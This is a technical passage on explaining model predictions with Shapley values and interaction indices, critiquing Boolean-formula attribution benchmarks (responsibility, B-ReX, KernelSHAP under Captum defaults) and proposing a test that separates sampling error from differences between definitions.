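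ProxySPEX relies on large interactions having subsets that are also large, but a pure parity has only one large coefficient. ProxySPEX's trees therefore have the same difficulty with it as the tree surrogates for Shapley values. SPEX does not assume this pattern and should find a three-bit parity easily, though a ten-bit parity exceeds the order it is set up for. The evidence that interactions are hierarchical comes from two tasks and small models, so it is weak grounds for ruling out XOR in another model.

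ProxySPEX helps only a little if someone wants just single Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues note in *PolySHAP* that it beats KernelSHAP when the budget is below five evaluations per input and performs about the same with more. Its main advantage is that it identifies the interactions.

### What to report

A list of attributions needs two additions: the largest interactions, and the share of the game's variation that the explanation fails to capture. SPEX and ProxySPEX measure the second with

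$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\big(\hat v(S)-v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S\big(v(S)-\bar v\big)^2},$$

where *v̂* is the value that the explanation predicts for a coalition and *v̄* is the average over all coalitions. The unexplained share is 1 − *R*². The table gives *R*² for functions with all bits equal to 1 and a zero baseline. The best fits are ordinary least-squares fits over all coalitions, without KernelSHAP's weights or constraints.

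| Game | Shapley values alone | Best additive fit | Best fit with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 3b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of two bits | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| XOR of two bits | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-bit parity | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values alone can give a negative *R*², meaning they predict the coalition values worse than a constant would. This can happen because KernelSHAP's constraints and weights favour very small and very large coalitions, whereas *R*² counts every coalition equally. Butler and colleagues mention negative *R*² values for SHAP on language models, so a negative *R*² doesn't by itself indicate XOR. The best additive fit is easier to interpret because its unexplained share lies between 0 and 1.

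The last row also helps detect interactions that the pair indices miss. Three-bit parity looks additive in a pairwise report based on Faith-Shap, but the fit with pairs leaves 100% of the variation unexplained. An analyst can therefore tell that more than two inputs interact, but not which ones.

A complete report for the office record would give the prediction (0.01), the average (0.24), the attributions for light (−0.04) and hour (−0.19), their interaction (−0.40), and the share of variation between coalitions that the best additive fit leaves unexplained (51%). It should also state that each attribution already includes half of the interaction. Otherwise, a reader may add the attributions and the interaction and get −0.63 instead of −0.23. Alternatively, the report can give the Möbius coefficients, which are 0.16 for light, 0.01 for hour and −0.40 for the interaction, and add up to −0.23.

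A report of interactions should name the index, the background and the highest order searched, because the results depend on these choices. For three-bit parity, the largest term is 4 in Möbius form and −1/2 in Fourier form, and a pairwise index may show no interaction. If the analyst picked the largest terms from a sample, their sizes are probably exaggerated, because chance errors help a term rank among the largest. Estimating the chosen terms again on new coalitions corrects this.

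With many inputs, *R*² also has to be estimated from a sample of coalitions, which must be different from those used to fit the explanation. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 random masks per example, and Butler and colleagues used 1,000. Such masks are rarely close to the input being explained. With a hundred inputs, 96% of masks keep between 40 and 60 of them, so a high *R*² mostly shows that the explanation works when about half the content is missing.

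This check can miss an interaction that appears only when nearly all inputs are present. Under a uniform background, 20-bit parity is worth 1/2 for every coalition except the full one, which 10,000 random masks would almost certainly miss. Comparing the full coalition with any of the 20 that omit one input reveals the jump. These 21 values take little compute, and an explanation that can't reproduce them doesn't capture what happens at the input being explained.

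## Testing attributions on Boolean formulas with known answers

Attributions are easier to check on Boolean formulas than on a model that predicts loan defaults, where the correct attributions are unknown. A truth table lists a formula's output for every possible input. With 12 variables, the table has 4,096 rows, few enough to check what happens when any combination of variables changes. A neural network can also learn the whole table without error, so that a bad explanation can't be blamed on poor training.

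Benchmark designers have to choose a definition of importance, because even a formula's truth table doesn't determine how much each variable matters. Their scores measure how far an explanation's attributions are from the values that definition gives.

### The earlier design

Tritscher, Ring and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data*, trained networks on simple formulas and tested eight explanation methods on the networks. According to the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets*, each dataset has 12 Boolean inputs and contains every combination of input values once. The label depends only on the first few inputs (the first two for XOR), and the rest are dummies.

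An input counts as relevant if it decides the value of the operation it feeds into, so in "true and false" only the false input is relevant. An explanation passes if its *k* highest-ranked inputs are exactly the *k* relevant ones. The University of Würzburg group's own summary, *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), reports that many of the methods failed even on plain XOR. Accuracy also fell quickly as "linear" functions, apparently those with only AND and OR, became more complex.

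Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues repeated and extended this experiment. They object that the earlier study used only a few hand-written formulas and that its definition of relevance is too coarse. In "true or true", flipping either input alone doesn't change the output, but they argue that both inputs still matter.

### Degree of responsibility

Their reference is the *degree of responsibility*, which comes from the theory of actual causation. To find it for an input *i*, look for a set *W* of other inputs, called a witness, that meets two conditions:

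- Flipping any subset of *W* leaves the output unchanged.
- Flipping *i* together with all of *W* changes the output.

If the smallest witness has *k* members, the responsibility of *i* is 1/(*k* + 1). If there is no witness, it is 0.

For AND at (1,1), flipping either bit changes the output. The empty set is a witness, so both bits have responsibility 1. At (0,0), flipping *a* alone doesn't change the output, but flipping both bits does. Each bit is therefore a witness for the other, and each gets 1/2. At (0,1), flipping *a* is enough, so *a* gets 1. The only possible witness for *b* is *a*, but flipping *a* already changes the output, which breaks the first condition. So *b* gets 0.

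Under XOR and parity, the empty set is always a witness, so every bit has responsibility 1 in every row. The table compares these responsibilities with exact Shapley values for two baselines, with an unassigned output counted as 1/2.

| Function and input | Responsibility (a, b) | Shapley values, absent means false | Shapley values, absent means unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND at (1,1) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
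| AND at (0,1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1/2, 0) |
| AND at (0,0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) | (−1/4, −1/4) |
| XOR at (1,1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1/4, −1/4) |
| XOR at (1,0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |

If we ignore signs and compare only proportions, the last column agrees with responsibility in every row, while the column before it agrees only for AND at (1,1). So the baseline determines whether exact Shapley values pass this test on two-bit formulas.

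For formulas that use each variable once, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues compute responsibility in two passes through the formula. The first pass counts how many variables have to flip to change each part, and the second uses these counts to find the smallest witnesses. For other formulas they search the whole truth table, which takes exponential time.

### The 2025 benchmark

They generated ten random formulas for each number of variables from 3 to 10. The monotonic formulas contain only AND and OR, while the non-monotonic ones may also contain NOT and XOR. For each formula, they trained a network with 12 inputs and six layers of 20 nodes until it reached 100% accuracy. The inputs that a formula doesn't use are dummies. The explanation methods came from Captum, a library for PyTorch models, and ran at default settings on every assignment.

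The exception was B-ReX, the method that Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues propose. It adapts ReX, a tool for explaining image classifiers that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe, and works as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into blocks.
2. For each block, find the smallest number of other blocks that have to become "unassigned" before the output depends on this one.
3. Give every input in the block a responsibility of 1 divided by one more than that number, or 0 if no combination works.
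4. Divide the blocks with non-zero responsibility again and repeat, using the previous estimates to spread responsibility evenly across the new blocks.

To compare an explanation with the reference, they treat both as distributions *P* and *Q* over the inputs and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}2.$$

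It is 0 for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. These are the averages for formulas with ten variables:

| Method | Monotonic | Non-monotonic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 | 1.5 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 | 1.4 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 | 1.5 |
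| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 | 0.8 |
| Input times gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 | 0.7 |
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 | 1.6 |

B-ReX also had the lowest divergence for every smaller number of variables. KernelSHAP and the sampled Shapley values did worse on non-monotonic formulas than on monotonic ones at every size. With three variables, KernelSHAP's divergence was 0.127 on monotonic formulas and 0.160 on non-monotonic ones.

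### Does sampling explain the gap?

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues blame the sign changes under XOR for making Shapley estimates sensitive to sampling. But they varied neither the number of samples nor the sampling method, so the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

Other results in the benchmark count against it. Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network, draw no random coalitions, yet their divergence rises by about the same factor as that of the Shapley estimators. The absolute increase is larger for the Shapley estimators (0.09 to 0.10, compared with 0.03 to 0.04), so something about the non-monotonic formulas may still hurt them more. The cause needn't be XOR, because these formulas also contain NOT.

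The accuracy scores from the repeat of the 2020 experiment are more informative, since they give the share of rows in which a method's top inputs were exactly the relevant ones. The table also gives the accuracy of random guessing, calculated for true and false inputs only. This calculation counts both inputs of an AND as relevant when both are false, and treats OR and combined formulas similarly.

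| Formula | KernelSHAP | Random guessing | Sampled Shapley values | DeepLift | B-ReX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.880 | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| OR | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.878 | 0.806 | 0.986 |
| XOR | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.692 | 0.826 | 1.000 |
| AND of two XORs | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.536 | 0.734 | 0.638 |

KernelSHAP fails on 93% of the rows for AND, so XOR can't be the main cause of its failure. Its scores are close to those of random guessing on all four formulas. It scores lower on XOR than on AND, but so does guessing, because XOR always has two relevant inputs while AND often has only one.

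Guessing would also explain a pattern in their longer formulas, which alternate XOR and AND. KernelSHAP's accuracy is between 0.030 and 0.038 when the number of variables is odd and between 0.002 and 0.004 when it is even. Odd-sized formulas end in an AND, where a single false input decides the output in a quarter of the rows and random guessing would identify it one time in twelve. Even-sized formulas end in an XOR, so at least two inputs are always relevant.

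The sampled Shapley values are better evidence that XOR matters, since their accuracy falls from 0.880 on AND to 0.692 on XOR. But accuracy also falls for DeepLift, from 0.958 to 0.826, and for Saliency, which uses only the size of the gradient, from 0.842 to 0.684. XOR seems to be harder for several kinds of methods, including ones that don't sample.

The 0.880 is also evidence about the baseline. Captum's *KernelShap* sets absent inputs to 0 unless the user chooses another value, and the sampled Shapley estimator has the same default. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues allow variables to be true, false or unassigned but don't say which numbers stand for these values. If 0 stood for false, every false input would be a dummy. In "true and false", the estimator could then rank the false input first only through a tie. Half the rows of the AND table are of this kind, so 0 probably stood for unassigned,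 and true and false may have been +1 and −1, for example.

In that case, the sign changes that their explanation relies on can't occur, at least if the network follows three-valued logic. Once a formula has a definite value in this logic, assigning more variables never changes it. As inputs join the coalition, the game's value therefore changes at most once, from the value for "unassigned" to the definite output. All non-zero contributions then have the same sign, whatever the formula. Two-bit XOR has the same coalition values as AND at (1,1), apart from the sign of the change, so its sampling error is the same.

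A trained network may behave differently from an ideal one on unassigned inputs, which would introduce interactions that aren't in the formula and might explain KernelSHAP's failure on AND. With an ideal network, "true and false" is an additive game when absent means unassigned, and KernelSHAP solves additive games exactly from any sample with a unique solution. It should therefore get at least half of the AND rows right, even with few samples. An accuracy of 0.068 suggests a cause other than sampling, such as the network's behaviour on unassigned inputs or the way the code called the estimator or ranked its results.

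### Other possible causes

Captum's default number of KernelSHAP samples is very small. The function's signature sets it to 25, although the parameter's description says 50. The source code uses two of the 25 for the empty and full coalitions, which leaves 23 random coalitions to determine 11 free coefficients. For AND at (1,1) with ten dummies and a false baseline, the large-sample covariance formula gives a standard error of about 0.20, against a true attribution of 0.5. For XOR it gives 0.41. The true errors will be larger, because 23 coalitions are not a large sample for this regression. XOR roughly doubles the error with this baseline, so the claim about sampling is right in direction, but the estimates for AND are also poor.

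By default, Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* averages over 25 joining orders, which takes about 300 model runs for 12 inputs, twelve times as many as KernelSHAP. Captum's exact version goes through every order and would need 12 × 12!, or about 5.7 billion, runs per row, so the benchmark's "Shapley values" must be the sampled ones. Their lead over KernelSHAP may come from the extra runs. For AND at (1,1) with a false baseline, KernelSHAP's estimate for one AND bit has about a third of the variance of the joining-order estimate at the same number of runs (variance times runs is about 1.0, against 3.0).

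A further problem is that Shapley values can be negative, while the divergence compares distributions. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues don't describe how they convert one into the other, and the choice can decide the result. Take XOR at (1,1) with absent inputs unassigned, where the exact attributions are −1/4 for both bits and 0 for the ten dummies. The normalised responsibility is 1/2 for each bit. Three common conversions give:

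| Conversion | Result | Divergence (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, divided by their sum | 1/2 for each XOR bit | 0 |
| Negative values set to zero, divided by the sum | all zeros, so no distribution | undefined |
| Softmax (exponentials, divided by their sum) | 0.067 for each XOR bit, 0.087 for each dummy | 0.49 |

The signs would reverse if the code explained the probability of the predicted class instead of that of "true". The second conversion would then also give 0.

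Dividing by the sum can also hide improvement in the estimates. For XOR at (1,1) with a false baseline, more samples bring the estimates closer to their true value of zero, but the division scales them back up, so the score may not improve.

Sampling error can help identify the XOR bits. With 25 joining orders, each XOR bit's estimate is an average of an odd number of +1s and −1s, so it can't be zero. The dummies get exactly zero, so ranking by absolute value puts the two XOR bits on top. An exact calculation would give all twelve inputs zero, so the ranking couldn't separate the XOR bits from the dummies.

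Responsibility and the Shapley value also measure different things, even without XOR. Consider "*x*₁, or both *x*₂ and *x*₃" when all three are true. Changing the output requires flipping *x*₁ and one of the others, so each input has responsibility 1/2. The exact Shapley values, after normalisation, are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because *x*₁ can make the formula true by itself. They diverge from equal shares by 0.057, even with no sampling error. B-ReX is meant to estimate responsibility, so its lead comes partly from the choice of responsibility as the reference.

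The benchmark has no uninformed method for comparison. On ten-bit parity, an explanation that gives all 12 inputs equal shares has a divergence of about 0.06 from responsibility, using natural logarithms. This figure doesn't carry over to random formulas, whose responsibilities are less even, but it shows that a low divergence alone is weak evidence of a good explanation. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, did include uninformed methods. In one of its tasks, simple edge-detection filters that ignore the model did better than explanation methods.

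### Other benchmarks with known answers

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested attributions on a broader range of interactions. They generated 2,000 synthetic models, each a sum of functions of one or more inputs, and varied the number of inputs and the number and order of interactions. The known answer is what each function adds to the output. For a function of two inputs, they compared its value with the sum of the two inputs' attributions.

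SHAP had the lowest error of the five methods Carmichael and Scheirer tested, but the errors of all five grew with the number of inputs and with the number and order of the interactions. They blame assumptions such as independent features and local linearity. This seems unlikely for SHAP. Under the marginal rule, if a group of inputs doesn't interact with the others, its exact attributions add up to the group's effect minus its average over the background. Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before comparing, so exact values would match these totals perfectly, however strongly the inputs interact or correlate. The growing error must therefore come mostly from estimation, for example from KernelSHAP's regression assigning part of an interaction's effect to inputs outside it.

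This supports the idea that interactions make Shapley estimates less accurate, although these models also differ in size and their interactions aren't specifically XOR. The same design can't detect information that exact Shapley values leave out. For XOR at (1,1) with a zero baseline, it would give the attributions (0, 0) a perfect score because their sum is correct.

More recent benchmarks don't fill the gap. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build networks by hand so that their workings are known in advance. True is encoded as +1 and false as −1, so a baseline of 0 is neither true nor false. Users can write any formula, including XOR, using AND, OR and NOT, but the package supplies correct attributions only for its separate AND and OR tests. For other formulas, its default score is infidelity, a general measure that doesn't need a known answer.

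Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the known answer for every input as the change in output when one component is removed. The following table shows how much this choice of definition matters for two true inputs, with absent inputs set to false.

| Function at (1,1) | Effect of removing each input | Responsibility | Exact Shapley values |
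|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| OR | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| XOR | −1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Even after normalisation, a method that perfectly reproduced any one of these columns would look wrong on at least one function if a benchmark used a different column.

### A test that separates the causes

A better test would compare each estimate with the exact Shapley values as well as with responsibility. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), a paper on fast and nearly exact Shapley values for product games, has a suitable protocol for the comparison with Shapley values. The protocol applies every method to the same game, with the same fitted model and inputs, and measures error as the largest absolute difference from that game's reference attributions.

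Exact Shapley values are practical to compute here. If absent variables are set to false, every coalition for every row is itself a row of the truth table, so 4,096 model runs give the exact attributions for the whole table. KernelSHAP with 25 samples per row takes 102,400 runs. If absent variables are left unassigned, each of the 12 variables can be true, false or unassigned, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them still takes fewer runs than the 1.2 million needed to sample 25 joining orders per row.

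The test would have these steps:

1. Generate formulas in matched pairs. Start with a random formula that contains XOR, then make a twin by replacing each XOR with AND or OR. Keep the variables, the NOTs and the structure the same.
2. For each formula, explain both the truth table itself and a trained network. State how the inputs code true, false and unassigned.
3. Compute exact Shapley values for at least two baselines, false and unassigned, and score them against responsibility. Fix the conversion to a distribution in advance, including what happens when all attributions are zero.
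4. Run KernelSHAP and permutation sampling with the same number of model runs, for example 25, 100, 400 and 1,600, with and without pairing. Use at least 20 random seeds for each.
5. Score every estimate twice, against the exact values of the same game without normalising, and against responsibility.
6. Include an explanation that gives every input an equal share.

Two cases can serve as calibration. Both use the truth table as the model and a baseline with every input false. For three-bit parity at (1,1,1), the exact attributions are equal and match normalised responsibility, so any divergence comes from sampling. For XOR at (1,0), the game is additive, so KernelSHAP has no sampling error once its regression has a unique solution. But the exact attributions are (1, 0), while normalised responsibility gives equal shares, and more samples cannot reduce the resulting divergence of 0.22.

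For the other formulas, let *s*(*B*) be an estimator's average divergence from responsibility with *B* model runs, and *e* the same average for the exact values. The subscripts X and M stand for the formulas with XOR and their twins. The gap between the two families then splits into two parts:

$$s_X(B)-s_M(B)=\underbrace{(e_X-e_M)}_{\text{exact values}}+\underbrace{\big[(s_X(B)-e_X)-(s_M(B)-e_M)\big]}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

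In the 2025 benchmark, KernelSHAP's gap at ten variables is 0.303 − 0.206 = 0.097, but without *e* there is no way to divide it. The estimation part can be negative, since sampling error sometimes improves a ranking. This is why the test also needs the direct error against exact values. The possible results would point to different causes:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The error against exact values is larger for XOR formulas than for their twins, and roughly halves when the budget quadruples | XOR increases sampling error |
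| Exact values for XOR formulas are further from responsibility than those for their twins | Under XOR, the Shapley value and responsibility differ more |
| The gap changes or disappears with another baseline | The choice of game |
| The truth table and the trained network give different exact values | The network's behaviour on unassigned inputs |
| Estimates settle on values other than the exact ones | An error in the code, or two different games |

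Several of these causes could act at once. If Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues' explanation is right, the first result should appear with their own baseline, and most of the 0.097 should disappear as the budget grows.
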